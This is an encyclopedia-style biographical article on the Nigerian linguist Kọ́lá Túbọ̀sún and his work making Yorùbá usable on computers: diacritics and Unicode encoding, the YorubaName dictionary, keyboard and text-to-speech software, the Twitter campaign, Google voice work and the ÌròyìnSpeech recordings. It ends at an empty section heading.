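# Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún: Nigerian linguist, writer and Yorùbá language technologist

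## Who is Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún, and how did the career begin?

Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún (born 22 September 1981 in Ibadan, Nigeria; often spelled Kola Tubosun) is a Nigerian linguist, writer, translator and film-maker. More than 40 million people speak Yorùbá, mainly in south-western Nigeria, but Túbọ̀sún could not correctly type his own full name on his first computer in 2001. Since the 2000s he has worked to make the language usable on computers, so that people can type it, search for it and hear software pronounce it. This work includes an online dictionary of names, keyboard software, and work with Twitter, Google and Oxford University Press's dictionaries. He has also published poetry and translations and directed a documentary film.

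### Tone marks and sub-dots

Yorùbá is a tone language, which means that the pitch of a syllable helps to decide which word it belongs to. English speakers change pitch too, but a rising "You have come?" only turns a statement into a question, and the word "come" keeps its meaning. In Yorùbá a change of pitch can produce a different word. The language has three levels: high, mid and low. Writers show them with tone marks, an acute accent over the vowel for high and a grave accent for low, and usually leave mid bare. A second kind of mark, the sub-dot, goes under ẹ, ọ and ṣ and makes them different letters from e, o and s (ṣ, for instance, has the sound that English spells "sh"). Tone marks and sub-dots together are the language's diacritics. Túbọ̀sún's *Yorùbá in Unicode* (2026), a paper on how computers encode the language, includes these four words:

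| Spelling | Pitch | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ọwọ́ | mid, high | hand |
| ọwọ̀ | mid, low | broom |
| ọ̀wọ̀ | low, low | respect |
| owó | mid, high | money |

Without diacritics, all four become "owo". The words for "hand" and "money" have the same tones, so only the sub-dots separate them in writing.

Whole sentences can have even more possible meanings. Túbọ̀sún took the sentence "Baba mi ni oko nla", written without diacritics, and worked out at least 55 English meanings for it, among them "Father moved inside the big farm" and "My bronze is a big car". Context would rule out most of these for a human reader, but finding the right one is harder for software that has to pronounce or translate the sentence.

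People were leaving out the marks long before computers. In the 1840s missionaries and Yorùbá clergy began to argue over how to write the language in Roman letters, and the Yorùbá Prayer Book of 1850 was published without diacritics. The secretary of the Church Missionary Society, the Anglican body behind much of this work, defended the decision in 1852, arguing that the marks might make it harder for people to learn to read. A conference in 1875 settled some basic rules, including the use of sub-dots. In 1965 the linguist Ayọ̀ Bámgbóṣé recommended that writers always mark tone.

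Computers then gave writers new reasons to skip the marks. English keyboards have no keys for them. Letters such as ọ́, which need both a sub-dot and a tone mark, are especially likely to display incorrectly, because software assembles them from parts that can shift or turn into empty boxes when text moves between programs. Some people respell their names by English sound rules instead, and Túbọ̀sún found Ọláwálé written as "Horlarwahley" on Facebook. Writers also leave out the marks from habit. Túbọ̀sún's *Marking Contour Tones in Yorùbá* (2026) describes a culture of omission in journalism, religious publishing and digital signs, where writers treat even the basic tone marks as optional. He concedes that it is hard to measure how much of the unmarked writing comes from the technology, and the 1850 Prayer Book is a reason not to blame technology for all of it.

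### Ibadan and the first dictionary of names

Túbọ̀sún grew up speaking Yorùbá at home, but his school fined pupils for using it, according to Global Press Journal's *Nigerian Scholar Creates an Online Home for Yoruba Names* (2015). Some teachers added an "n" to his surname and wrote Túnbọ̀sún, and his family kept correcting them. Both forms come from a phrase meaning "continue to" and differ by dialect. In his blog essay *The Orthographies of Our Discontent* (2025), Túbọ̀sún suggests that memories like these may have led him to linguistics.

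Túbọ̀sún has commonly used the short form of his name since 1999, when he could not get "Kolawole Olatubosun" on Yahoo's sign-up page and it offered "Kola Tubosun" instead. He kept the full name for official documents, and his master's thesis bears the surname Ọlátúbọ̀sún.

He studied linguistics and African languages at the University of Ibadan and received his bachelor's degree in 2005. To write Yorùbá for a course, he typed the text plain and then replaced vowels one at a time from Microsoft Word's symbol menu. The menu had vowels with a sub-dot and vowels with a tone mark, but none with both. Third-party programs could sometimes add the missing mark, but the characters often broke when he converted the file to PDF or moved it to another computer to print. A document that had taken days could end up full of boxes in place of letters. Túbọ̀sún remembers this as "a nightmare for class assignments,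 term papers, and long essays".

In March 2005 he and three other Ibadan students went to Kenya on a socio-cultural exchange and spent some time at Moi University in Eldoret. He mentions the exchange in KTravula's *To the East and Back* (2015).

For his final-year project, Túbọ̀sún made a multimedia dictionary of about 1,000 Yorùbá names on a compact disc because he did not want to hand in the usual bound volume. He put the names in alphabetical order and friends recorded the pronunciations, so that a user could click on a name to learn its spelling, meaning and sound. Hearing a name can make its meaning clear when the spelling alone does not. Global Press Journal explains that Túbọ̀sún's own first name, written without diacritics, could mean the kola nut, an instruction to get a tribal mark, or "he did not survive".

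Names also suited the purpose because Yorùbá names are often compressed phrases. Kọ́láwọlé means roughly "brings wealth into the house", and without the tones that phrase can be lost. Word processors treated such names as mistakes. Ten years after the project, in *Cultural Export* (2015), an article from the Nigerian newspaper ThisDay, Túbọ̀sún still complained about the red line that Microsoft Word drew under them. By then he was rebuilding the dictionary as a website, YorubaName.com, because a disc could reach only people who had a copy.

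### Teaching and research in Illinois

In August 2009 Túbọ̀sún went to Southern Illinois University Edwardsville (SIUE) as a language teaching assistant under Fulbright, the US government's international exchange scheme. SIUE's *Alumnus Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún's Work on Preserving African Languages* (2019) records that he taught Yorùbá in the foreign languages department for one school year. The post involved more than teaching. Balloumi, a Tunisian scholar who held a Fulbright post there a decade later, told SIUE (2019) that the programme expected him to teach, take courses and "serve as a cultural ambassador of my country".

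He taught largely through stories and songs. At the end of the first semester, the students wrote short stories in English with Yorùbá characters, which let him see how much of the language and culture they had taken in. In the second semester, they chose Yorùbá songs and had three weeks to learn them. Túbọ̀sún explained the words, and a Nigerian student rehearsed the class every Wednesday and found the costumes. The students performed on the last day of class, and Túbọ̀sún described the performance on KTravula, the blog he had started when he arrived in America.

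Túbọ̀sún had invited the head of department and a reporter from the student newspaper, The Alestle, to watch. On 22 April 2010 the paper published Jason Frazier's article "Fulbright scholar brings Nigerian culture to SIUE". The article was supposed to be about the students but was about their teacher instead, and Túbọ̀sún asked on the blog what had happened to the photographs of the singing.

The ambassador part of his job included public talks. In one he explained the mark on his face, the meaning of Yorùbá names, masquerades and the writing of Wole Soyinka, and compared the Washington Monument with the Ọ̀pá Ọ̀rányàn, a stone monument in the Yorùbá city of Ifẹ̀. After hearing a graduate student speak about the good and the bad in India, he admitted on KTravula that his own talk two weeks earlier had been "mainly a positive representation of myself and culture".

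Túbọ̀sún returned to SIUE as a graduate student in the autumn of 2010 and finished in 2012. Biographies disagree about the subject of his degree. NigeriansTalk's *Kola Tubosun* lists a master's in linguistics, while the university calls it a Master of Arts in Teaching English as a Second Language. Túbọ̀sún named both subjects in a guide for new students on KTravula, where he wrote that he studied "Linguistics/Teaching English as a Second Language" in the English department.

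The thesis, *Studies of initial tonal acquisition by American English speakers learning Yoruba*, grew out of teaching and hearing Americans say his name. On KTravula (2011), he asked why friends rhymed Kọ́lá with "cola" or "caller". English speakers seemed to pronounce nearly every two-syllable word with the same high-low pattern. A course on second-language acquisition contributed the critical period hypothesis, the idea that learning a language becomes difficult or impossible after a certain age.

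For the experiment he used elicited imitation, in which participants repeat an utterance they hear so that the researcher can compare the copy with the model. The participants were adult speakers of American English. They produced the mid tone least reliably of the three. They also made frequent errors with contour tones involving high and low tones, where the pitch rises or falls within one syllable.

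While working on the thesis, Túbọ̀sún wondered in KTravula's *Break Time/Tone* why such learners could cope with music if, as some researchers claimed, a limited "pitch range" was to blame for their difficulty. He found that his participants struggled to keep the tones apart even when their pitch range fell within the norms for native speakers. He concludes that the difficulty lies in judging one pitch against another.

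In April 2012, with his thesis half written, he made a bolder claim on KTravula that nothing prevents anyone from acquiring tone at any age, although their first language has some influence. The experiment only partly supports this claim. Beginners' imitations can show which tones they find difficult, but not how much they would improve after years of practice.

During his master's he also worked part-time at the International Institute of St. Louis, which helps displaced people settle in the United States. The staff taught English and American culture to adults, many of whom had spoken only their mother tongue before war drove them out. In *Crossing Borders* (2025), a talk at Boston University, Túbọ̀sún said that living in Nigeria, where English dominates public business, had made it easy to imagine that everyone had some experience of English. He learned otherwise by teaching adults who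 had never heard "A for Apple, B for Ball".

### KTravula and the CNN award

Túbọ̀sún began KTravula in August 2009 to document his travel, studies and teaching in America, and at one point posted almost twice a day. He kept posting after the fellowship ended in 2010 and widened his subjects to language, literature, Nigerian affairs and some investigative reporting. He later drew on his three years in Illinois for a book of poems, *Edwardsville by Heart*.

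The post on KTravula that drew the most notice was *Abeokuta's Living History*, which Túbọ̀sún wrote after a 2014 visit to Abẹ́òkuta, a Nigerian city about two hours' drive from Lagos. It tells how the Ẹ̀gbá people settled around the Olúmọ Rock in 1830 after fleeing war, and how people freed from slavery returned there by way of Sierra Leone. Residents spoke of many wars with the women soldiers of Dahomey, in what is now Benin, but Samuel Johnson's *The History of the Yorubas* records only one invasion, in 1846, so Túbọ̀sún asked a Beninese friend what school textbooks there had taught. He also retold Soyinka's account of Bẹ́kuta, a Jamaican settlement that freed slaves had named after the Abẹ́òkuta they remembered.

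In 2015 the piece made him a finalist for the CNN MultiChoice African Journalist awards. CNN's announcement of 14 September lists "Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún, Blogger at ktravula.com, Nigeria" among 31 finalists from 15 countries, but gives neither the title of his entry nor its category (CNN, 2015). Those details come from Túbọ̀sún, who wrote after the ceremony in Nairobi that he had been a finalist in the "Culture" category, and who added a note to the Abẹ́òkuta post on 13 October saying that it had been "highly commended". The top prize went to Hyacinthe Boowurosigue Sanou, a newspaper journalist from Burkina Faso. Túbọ̀sún has also called himself the first blogger shortlisted in the prize's 20 years, but CNN's announcement does not mention this.

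### Back in Lagos

While a student in Illinois, Túbọ̀sún co-edited *Edo North* (2011), a collection of field studies on the languages and lands of the northern Edo people of Nigeria, in honour of the linguist Ben Elugbe. The subject was close to the work of Ronald Schaefer, one of Túbọ̀sún's teachers at SIUE, who had built a career on documenting Emai, another Nigerian language.

After graduating in 2012, Túbọ̀sún returned to Nigeria and taught English in a Lagos secondary school until 2015, rather than taking a university post. He ran a Twitter account about the fun and the difficulties of being a Nigerian English teacher, and edited *The Sail*, an anthology of writing by pupils at Whitesands School in Lagos. Teaching English was an odd job for someone whose own school had fined children for speaking Yorùbá. In mid-January 2015, while still teaching, he started work on the website that would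 put his student dictionary online.

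## What is the YorubaName project, and what writing problems does it try to solve?

YorubaName.com is a free online dictionary of Yorùbá personal names that volunteers write and edit. It replaced a compact disc Túbọ̀sún made as a student. The same volunteers have since made TTSYoruba, a program that reads Yorùbá aloud, and keyboard software for typing Yorùbá and Igbo, another major Nigerian language.

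### How a name gets into the dictionary

When the site opened, VOA's *Online Dictionary Helps Nigerians Decode Their Names* reported that many Yorùbá people Túbọ̀sún had met did not know what their own names meant. He paid for the work with small donations, and an online appeal between January and March 2015 raised a little over $5,445 (Túbọ̀sún 2019, *Four years at YorubaName.com*). A test version with more than 2,000 names went online on 19 February 2016, as TechCabal (2016), a Nigerian technology news site, had announced the day before. By January 2019 the dictionary had over 6,500 names. It now has more than 10,000, a goal the volunteers had once set.

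Anyone can suggest a name on the YorubaName homepage. Suggestions go into a queue for editors, because some people send pranks or names that are not Yorùbá. *What Do Lexicographers Do at YorubaName?*, a guide for volunteers, describes two ranks of editor. A Basic Lexicographer can accept or reject suggestions, correct tone marks and research meanings, but cannot publish or delete an entry. A Professional Lexicographer approves and publishes this work, and can also publish their own entries without anyone else's approval.

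A full entry gives the name with its diacritics, its meaning and pronunciation, the smaller words inside it, and the places where people use it. Editors can publish an entry once they fill in a few required fields, and visitors can send corrections through an "improve this entry" button. Volunteers without regular internet access can collect names in a spreadsheet and upload them later.

### Why some names have two spellings

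The dictionary has entries for both Délànọ̀ and Délànà. Túbọ̀sún prefers Délànà, but he explains in *The Orthographies of Our Discontent* that people use both, and that his preference should not stop someone who searches for Délànọ̀ from finding it. He points out that a good English dictionary has room for both "specialize" and "specialise".

He wrote the essay in September 2025 during a quarrel over an art exhibition in Lagos. The Nigerian-American artist Uzo Njoku had used the word "Ówàḿbẹ̀", a popular term for loud, colourful parties, and critics insisted that the only correct spelling was "Ówàńbẹ̀". A group calling itself the Yorùbá Youths Council petitioned the Lagos State government to stop the show.

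The word comes from "Ó wà ní ibẹ̀" ("it's there"), which has an n. But speakers close their lips for the b that follows, which turns the n into an m, just as English speakers tend to say "imput" for "input". Túbọ̀sún argues that nobody can hear a difference between the two spellings. The dictionary treats Olúwańbẹ and Olúwaḿbẹ, two spellings of a name meaning "God exists", in the same way.

He adds in the essay that standards still exist. His tolerance is compatible with his campaign for tone marks, because readers who see m instead of n in these words will still say them correctly, but without tone marks they may have to guess which word the writer meant.

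### The keyboard

On 7 August 2015, six months before the dictionary opened, the volunteers released free keyboard layouts for Windows and Mac. The key combinations use "h" for a high tone and "l" for a low one. According to the announcement, *Yorùbá Keyboard Layouts for Mac and Windows* (2015), other tools already existed, especially for Windows. Laila Le Guen, an editor and translator on the team, had made a Mac layout for personal use because none existed. She called the earlier efforts "scattered and inconsistent" in Global Voices' *A Specially Designed Keyboard Allows Yorùbá and Igbo Speakers to Type Their Languages* (2016). The new package let people type in much the same way on both systems.

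The team added Igbo to the keyboard on 29 July 2016. Túbọ̀sún's recent papers date the keyboard's first release to 2016, but the announcement shows that the Yorùbá version came out a year earlier. The keyboard is now called WriteYoruba.

A keyboard doesn't help people much if they don't know which marks a word needs. In March 2018 the team held a four-hour class on tone marking in Lagos, which cost 5,000 naira a place. *It's Time for an Online Yorùbá Dictionary*, a later post on the project's blog, introduced a plan for a dictionary that would define Yorùbá words in Yorùbá, supported by $8,000 from a Nigerian couple.

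The project's keyboard software cannot prevent text from being corrupted after it leaves the writer's computer. Túbọ̀sún used the software to type an article for the Nigerian newspaper The Guardian about the demolition of a national monument. In the printed paper, all the tone-marked vowels had turned into boxes or unrecognisable characters, although the version on his own blog was fine.

### Why ọ́ causes trouble and á does not

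Computers store text as numbers, and Unicode assigns each character a number, called a code point. Some letters with marks have their own code point, while others can only be stored as a letter followed by a separate mark, which software must place above or below the letter.

| Letter | What the computer stores | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| á | á | 1 |
| ọ | ọ | 1 |
| ọ́ | ọ, then an acute accent | 2 |
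| ộ (a Vietnamese letter) | ộ | 1 |

Four such Yorùbá letters, ọ́, ọ̀, ẹ́ and ẹ̀, have no precomposed character. To display one, a program has to position the accent using instructions in the font. Fonts that lack good instructions cause some of the shifting accents and empty boxes.

Software can also miscount the letters in a name. "Kọ́lá" has four letters but at least five code points. Túbọ̀sún recalls in *Yorùbá in Unicode* that Twitter counted it as six characters when posts were limited to 140. Unicode also allows á to be stored as two code points, a plain a and an accent, which would bring the total to six.

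The two ways of storing á look identical on screen, but a program that compares them number by number will find no match, so a search can miss the word. Software can avoid this by normalising text, which means converting it to one standard form. The usual form for general text, NFC, joins a letter and its marks into a precomposed character wherever possible. It turns a plain a and an accent into á, but has to leave ọ́ as two code points.

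In *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus*, Túbọ̀sún, Aremu and colleagues (2026) report finding these problems in a collection of Yorùbá sentences they were preparing to release. Editors had checked the sentences by hand in 2022 for a speech-recording project. Of the 25,001 lines, 15,451 were not in NFC, and many sentences contained the same letter stored in both ways. The editors had worked on the text for months without noticing because the difference wasn't visible on screen.

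Every letter counted in that figure of 15,451 had a precomposed character that the typing tools had failed to use, and converting the file to NFC fixed them. The conversion could not help with ọ́, ọ̀, ẹ́ and ẹ̀, which have no precomposed characters. At least one of these four letters appears in 22,642 of the 24,905 sentences left after cleaning, or 90.9%. They occur 69,038 times, so a program that counts code points will find about 5% more characters in the corpus than a human reader would.

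The missing characters matter less for search. Túbọ̀sún and colleagues note that exact matching still works if both texts are in the same normalised form. Some of the search failures described in *Yorùbá in Unicode* have other causes. In the British Library's catalogue, Túbọ̀sún found a 1901 book whose title had an ogonek, a small hook used in Polish, in place of the sub-dot. A search for the correct spelling misses the book, and would still miss it if Unicode had a single code point for ọ́.

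He also gets different results when he searches the internet for "Kola Tubosun" and "Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún". Precomposed characters would not fix this either, because á already has one and still does not match a plain a. The search program has to ignore the marks, as the one on YorubaName.com does when someone types a name without them.

### Can Unicode add the four letters?

In September 2026, Túbọ̀sún called in *Yorùbá in Unicode* for a formal proposal to encode ọ́, ọ̀, ẹ́ and ẹ̀ as single (precomposed) characters. His main argument is fairness. Vietnamese also stacks marks on its vowels, but it has precomposed characters for them because Unicode encoded them before it froze the list of combinations that NFC can join. In the mid-1990s, a University of Pennsylvania group considered asking for more precomposed African letters, but dropped the idea because software was getting better at handling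 separate marks. Túbọ̀sún thinks this optimism about software was partly mistaken and the case should be reopened.

The obstacle is Unicode's promise to keep normalised text stable. According to a Unicode Consortium document, once a program has normalised a piece of text, "it will never change if subsequently normalized again", whichever version of the standard the program uses. If Unicode now added a single character for ọ́ and NFC began to convert the existing pair into it, Yorùbá text already in NFC would change the next time a program normalised it, breaking that promise.

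Unicode could keep the promise by adding the character and excluding it from composition. NFC would then split the new ọ́ back into ọ and an accent, so writers would lose the single character whenever software normalised their text. Túbọ̀sún describes this mechanism and concedes that the four letters "cannot usefully be encoded now". The ÌròyìnSpeech paper, which he and his colleagues published in October, goes further, stating that none can now be added. Yet in the conclusion to *Yorùbá in Unicode*, he calls precomposed characters the most durable solution.

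The Unicode Consortium's *Stability Policy for the Unicode Standard* explains that limits on changes protect software that people already use. Mark Davis's *NFC FAQ*, to which the Consortium refers readers for details, gives backwards compatibility as the reason for freezing composition.

Túbọ̀sún asks why Unicode cannot instead treat the four letters as new characters, as it does with emoji. An emoji usually has no older spelling that it must match, but a new ọ́ would look exactly like the existing pair. If Unicode declared the two unrelated, Yorùbá would gain a more reliable letter but also another search problem, because a search for one spelling would miss the other.

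Better fonts and software offer more hope. In a 2008 conference paper, Osborn, Anderson and Kodama argued that Unicode already covered African languages written in Roman letters, and blamed the remaining trouble on fonts and old operating systems. Túbọ̀sún replies that being able to represent a language is not enough if the text breaks in ordinary use. His complaint is fair, but the text of his Guardian article stayed intact on the blog and broke in the newspaper, which suggests that the newspaper's software was at fault.

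### Names that say the opposite of what they mean

Even a correctly encoded name can be misleading if its spelling has no place for one of its tones. Yorùbá writers normally show a contour tone by doubling the vowel, so that each copy can carry one mark. In bọ́ọ̀lù ("ball"), for example, the doubled vowel shows a fall from high to low. But families rarely accept an extra vowel in a name, and in *Marking Contour Tones in Yorùbá* Túbọ̀sún shows what can happen as a result.

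The name usually written Fájuyì begins with a short form of Ifá, the Yorùbá system of divination and its associated deity. In speech, the first syllable falls from high to low, and this fall means "not". A full spelling would be Fáàjuyì, but most people write only one a, with a high-tone mark, which leaves out the "not". Fájuyì therefore literally means "Ifá lets honour go to waste", although the parents meant that Ifá did not let honour go to waste.

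Túbọ̀sún proposes marking both tones on one vowel. A circumflex (^) would show a falling tone and a caron (ˇ) a rising one, so Fáàjuyì would become Fâjuyì. He lists ten names whose usual spelling gives an unintended meaning, including Kúpolúyì, which appears to mean "Death took the honourable one" but should mean that Death did not.

The linguist D. L. Olmsted had already used both symbols to transcribe Yorùbá sounds in 1951, and people in south-western Nigeria have long drawn similar wedges by hand. The official spelling once had a tilde for contour tones, but in 1974 a committee recommended dropping it. Túbọ̀sún wants ˇ and ^ to become part of everyday spelling and has added them to WriteYoruba. On a Mac, users type ˇ with Option and comma, and ^ with Option and full stop. On Windows, they use AltGr instead of Option.

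The proposal would add to the encoding problem, because the caron letters ọ̌ and ẹ̌ have no single code points and can break in the same way as ọ́. The circumflex letters ộ and ệ already have single code points because Vietnamese uses them.

The need is also stronger for names than for other words. Túbọ̀sún suggests fônù for "phone", which people now write as fóònù. He counted 840 uses of 65 English loanwords with this kind of falling tone in the ÌròyìnSpeech sentences, and every one had a doubled vowel. The editors were following the accepted convention, so the count doesn't show how people would write on their own, but it does show that the convention works for ordinary words. Túbọ̀sún leaves the doubled spellings valid and says people may keep writing their own names as they always have.

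### Giving the dictionary a voice

The dictionary also needed to let people hear the names. Recording thousands of them would have been slow and expensive, and every new entry would have needed another recording. Túbọ̀sún explains in *YorubaName Now Has Audio!* (2017) that the team decided to build text-to-speech software instead. A second appeal raised $1,672. Túbọ̀sún wrote the pronunciation rules and recorded the voice, Adédayọ̀ Olúòkun turned the rules into software, and Dadépọ̀ Adérẹ̀mí built it into the dictionary.

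In a 2019 speech, Túbọ̀sún dated TTSYoruba to 2016, but the project's own posts suggest it launched later. They date the dictionary's audio to October 2017 and a separate website, where people can type any Yorùbá text, to that November. The team had made the technical breakthrough in 2015 but lacked the money to finish.

The program works by joining short recordings together, as Túbọ̀sún, Olúòkun and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Situational Speech Synthesizer for Yorùbá*. Yorùbá has 18 consonants and seven vowels, which make 126 consonant-vowel pairs. Túbọ̀sún recorded each pair at five pitches (low, mid, high, falling and rising) and each vowel alone at three pitches, for a total of 651 recordings.

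The program chooses a recording for each syllable based on its tone mark and the syllable before it. In Adébọ̀wálé, the syllable bọ̀ has a low tone but follows a high one, so the program uses the falling version. The next syllable, wá, has a high tone but follows a fall, so the program uses the rising version. These glides come from neighbouring tones and need no special spelling, unlike the fall in Fâjuyì, where one syllable has two tones of its own.

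The letter n is harder because it can begin a syllable, show that the vowel before it is nasal, or form a syllable by itself. The program has rules to tell these uses apart, but they fail on names such as Ìtànìfẹ́, which joins ìtàn and ìfẹ́. The rules attach the n to the second word, so an editor has to enter an exception by hand.

The program relies on tone marks, so it mispronounces text that lacks them. The website, TTSYorùbá, invites people to check their own tone marking by listening to the result. Whole sentences are more difficult, because a speaker's pitch drifts down over a sentence and the program cannot adjust its recordings to match this drop.

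Between 26 June and 2 July 2026, 50 people rated the voice online. The researchers recruited them from the dictionary's contributors and through its social media, and 43 described themselves as native or near-native speakers. Each person heard ten names, plus a practice item and an attention check, and scored each name from 1 to 5 for how natural it sounded and how easy it was to understand, giving 500 ratings of each kind.

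| Type of name | Naturalness | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Level tones only | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| With n or m as a separate syllable | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Contour tone, doubled vowel | 4.10 | 4.52 |
| Contour tone, new mark | 4.14 | 4.60 |
| All names | 4.08 | 4.55 |

Listeners understood the names well, but many complained that the voice was too slow and paused between syllables. The scores are encouraging for such a simple method, though people who already followed the project may have rated it generously. The study also did not compare the voice with human recordings or rival programs.

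The researchers believe theirs is the first published listener test of a Yorùbá text-to-speech system. *Evaluating Yoruba Text-to-Speech Systems*, a smaller study by Moshood, Olufemi and colleagues, arguably fits that description. They compared four other systems, then tried computer speech, human speech and Braille with five students.

To test the new contour marks, the researchers gave each listener two names, each in both spellings (for example, Adéníkẹ̀ẹ́ and Adéníkẹ̌). They found no significant difference in 100 matched comparisons and concluded that the two notations are "perceptually equivalent". But the program converts ẹ̌ into ẹ̀ẹ́ before producing speech and treats the two spellings identically from then on, so listeners were rating the same sound twice. The result confirms that the conversion works, but provides very little evidence about whether readers will understand or accept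 the new marks.

The best evidence on that question came by accident from one listener, who wrote that the doubled spelling Akẹ́kọ̀ọ́ ("student") looked "off" and approved of Akẹ́kọ̌. A proper test would have people read unfamiliar names aloud in both spellings, without hearing them first. Túbọ̀sún plans instead to track how often people type the marks into TTSYoruba and, with their permission, into WriteYoruba.

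## What did Túbọ̀sún do with technology companies, and what is the argument about AI?

Túbọ̀sún and the YorubaName volunteers could write their own software, but most Nigerians spent their time online in programs owned by American companies. From 2011 he tried to get Yorùbá into those programs too, first by lobbying Twitter and later by working for Google.

### The campaign for Twitter in Yorùbá

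In 2011 Twitter opened a Translation Center, where volunteers could translate the site's menus and buttons. Twitter already offered seven European and East Asian languages and said it would add Indonesian, Russian and Turkish next, but it announced no African languages. Túbọ̀sún urged readers of his blog to request Yorùbá, but then heard that a backlog of more popular languages would delay it.

Túbọ̀sún declared 1 March 2012 Tweet Yoruba Day and asked people to post in Yorùbá all day, copying in Twitter's translation desk. He suggested songs, poems or book titles for anyone short of ideas. Twitter was already available in more than two dozen languages, including Danish, Finnish and Norwegian. As he recalled in KTravula's *How are Yoruba speakers using Twitter?* (2013), an official replied that the company had heard the message but needed more time for logistical reasons. That May, The Next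 Web (2012) reported that Twitter was opening translation into six more languages, which included Afrikaans but not Yorùbá.

The campaigners held a second tweeting day in 2013. Global Voices' *Nigerians Shake Up Twitter with Yoruba-Language Tweets* (2013) described it as both a celebration of the language and a way to press the company. Participants posted about 38,000 tweets, up from 24,000 the year before, according to Technext's *Swahili Becomes First African Language Recognized by Twitter* (2018). A Twitter employee had meanwhile asked Túbọ̀sún which dialect official Yorùbá uses, and he had named the north-western dialect of Ọ̀yọ́. In a grant application that Global Voices (2014) published in April 2014, he reported three tweeting days and a direct line to the head of Twitter's translation work, but Twitter was still not available in Yorùbá.

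Twitter finally added Yorùbá to its Translation Center in November 2014, which allowed volunteers to begin translating the site. Hotnaijawave's *Twitter Can Now Be Translated Into Yoruba* (2014) describes Túbọ̀sún and other volunteers starting on the site's standard glossary. Some later accounts, however, treat the Yorùbá version as finished at that point. BusinessDay, for example, wrote that Twitter in Yorùbá "was launched".

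Twitter probably never became available in Yorùbá. In May 2018 Technext reported that the campaign had still not reached its goal. In an October 2019 speech at the University of Sussex, which he posted on KTravula, Túbọ̀sún said only that Twitter "tried to create a Yorùbá language platform". Yorùbá is also missing from the 34 languages in X's *Supported languages and browsers*, but that list covers only the buttons and posts that other websites embed, and X itself supports more languages.

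Twitter did translate Yorùbá posts into English using Google Translate, a different feature that worked badly. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2020) judged that perhaps a few words would come out right. In *In Africa, rescuing the languages that Western tech ignores* (2021), O'Brien and Asadu cite Omolewa Adedipe's post that if the land is not peaceful or merry, "you're responsible for it". Twitter translated this as "If you are not happy, if you are not happy".

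### Google and the Nigerian English voice

Túbọ̀sún worked at Google twice. He told Isele Magazine that he was there from October 2015 to July 2016 and again from February to December 2019. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for language data, describes him as a linguist there "between 2015 and 2019", which omits the gap of more than two and a half years.

Google first hired him as a full-time contractor to lead the team creating a Nigerian English voice. The team did most of the work during that first contract, and by its last weeks the project was almost suspended. Google released the voice in Google Assistant and Maps in July 2019, after he had returned. Because the voice speaks English, it didn't help people who speak only Yorùbá, but it could pronounce local names such as Ajọ́sẹ̀ Adéògún Street, which is useful to drivers in Lagos.

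During the suspension in 2016, he used his free time to collect the special characters needed to write Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and several smaller Nigerian languages, and asked friends on Facebook for help. The project had no name, and he learned what it was for only in 2018, when he saw the result in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. He also worked on correcting Google Translate, which translated Èṣù, a Yorùbá trickster god, as the devil. He later returned to the subject in his poetry collection *Èṣù at the Library*.

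Some Nigerians disliked the new voice. In the Sussex speech, Túbọ̀sún said the complaints that interested him were not about mispronunciation. One person had asked, roughly, why anyone should have to listen to a "local" voice, and others did not want a computer that sounded like them. He connected this to a colleague at the Lagos school where he had taught, also a linguistics graduate, who thought it "unprofessional" for staff to speak Yorùbá at work. Túbọ̀sún asked whether French would be unprofessional too, and the colleague said that was different. Túbọ̀sún was citing a few tweets from memory and thought such people might well be a minority. He had also seen journalists interview taxi drivers who used the voice every day and were grateful for it.

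In January 2020 the Oxford English Dictionary added 29 Nigerian English entries, including "danfo" (a minibus) and "okada" (a motorcycle taxi). Túbọ̀sún had consulted on them but was unenthusiastic about the result. He told Isele Magazine that the dictionary had acted "to enrich English, not really to enrich Nigeria or Nigerian English", as English had done with words from Hindi and Arabic. He was more interested in what Nigerians could do themselves. Dictionaries and technology companies both work from published text, so he advised writers to insist on their own phrasing when foreign editors want changes. He also wanted Nigerian schools to stop marking pupils down for Nigerian pronunciation.

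### Recording 42 hours of Yorùbá

During his second period at Google, Túbọ̀sún helped make a free collection of Yorùbá recordings. He describes it in Imminent's *Making Machines Speak Yorùbá* as the only clean, modern and usable one online at the start of 2022, but it was just five hours long. Speech software is trained on recordings paired with exact transcripts, and little of the Yorùbá on the internet is suitable. People usually type Yorùbá without diacritics, while radio and YouTube recordings rarely come with transcripts and often mix Yorùbá with English.

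In early 2022 Imminent, the research centre of the translation company Translated, gave him and four colleagues €20,000 to make a larger collection, called ÌròyìnSpeech. According to *ÌròyìnSpeech* (Ògúnrèmí, Túbọ̀sún and colleagues, 2023), the team took 11,115 sentences from existing datasets of news and translated articles, and produced about 12,000 more, partly by adapting short stories that Túbọ̀sún had translated into Yorùbá. Editors checked the diacritics on every word, shortened sentences that might trip a reader, and toned down divisive religious language. They also wrote some sentences to include rare sounds, such as m as a syllable by itself.

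The team bought a portable recording booth and put it first in a private study, then in an office at the University of Lagos, where it stayed for other researchers to use. Eighty volunteers aged 18 to 69 each read 250 lines. The paper describes one-hour sessions, but Túbọ̀sún remembers them taking three or four hours. The volunteers averaged about 20 minutes of usable speech each.

At first the team recorded with Audacity, a free audio editor, and had to cut hour-long files into sentences by hand. Google had its own program for this kind of work but had not released it, so Iroro Orife, an audio engineer on the team, wrote a replacement called Yorùbá Voice SpeechRecorder. It showed the reader one line at a time and saved each line as a separate file, without the chatter in between. The team used it to record more than 65% of their lines.

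They then listened to every line. If a reader had said something slightly different but grammatical, they changed the text to match. They repaired small faults in the audio and re-recorded lines spoiled by problems such as rustling paper or phone notifications, usually with a different speaker.

The final figures are 42 hours of recordings and 80 speakers, down from the 50 hours and 100 speakers in Túbọ̀sún's early account. Another 108 volunteers recorded six of the 42 hours through Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech-collection website. The team itself recorded about 36 hours, with 26 from the 80 volunteers and ten from one man and one woman, who each read thousands of lines so that the team could build complete synthetic voices.

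The grant works out at about €476 for each of the 42 hours, or about €550 if the Common Voice recordings are left out. Túbọ̀sún argues that others could repeat the project in any African language for the same €20,000. But his team was unpaid and the speakers received only small gifts, so a group that had to pay wages would need a much larger grant. The project also took almost two years instead of the planned 18 months, partly because the team had to put their paid jobs first.

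### What software learned from the recordings

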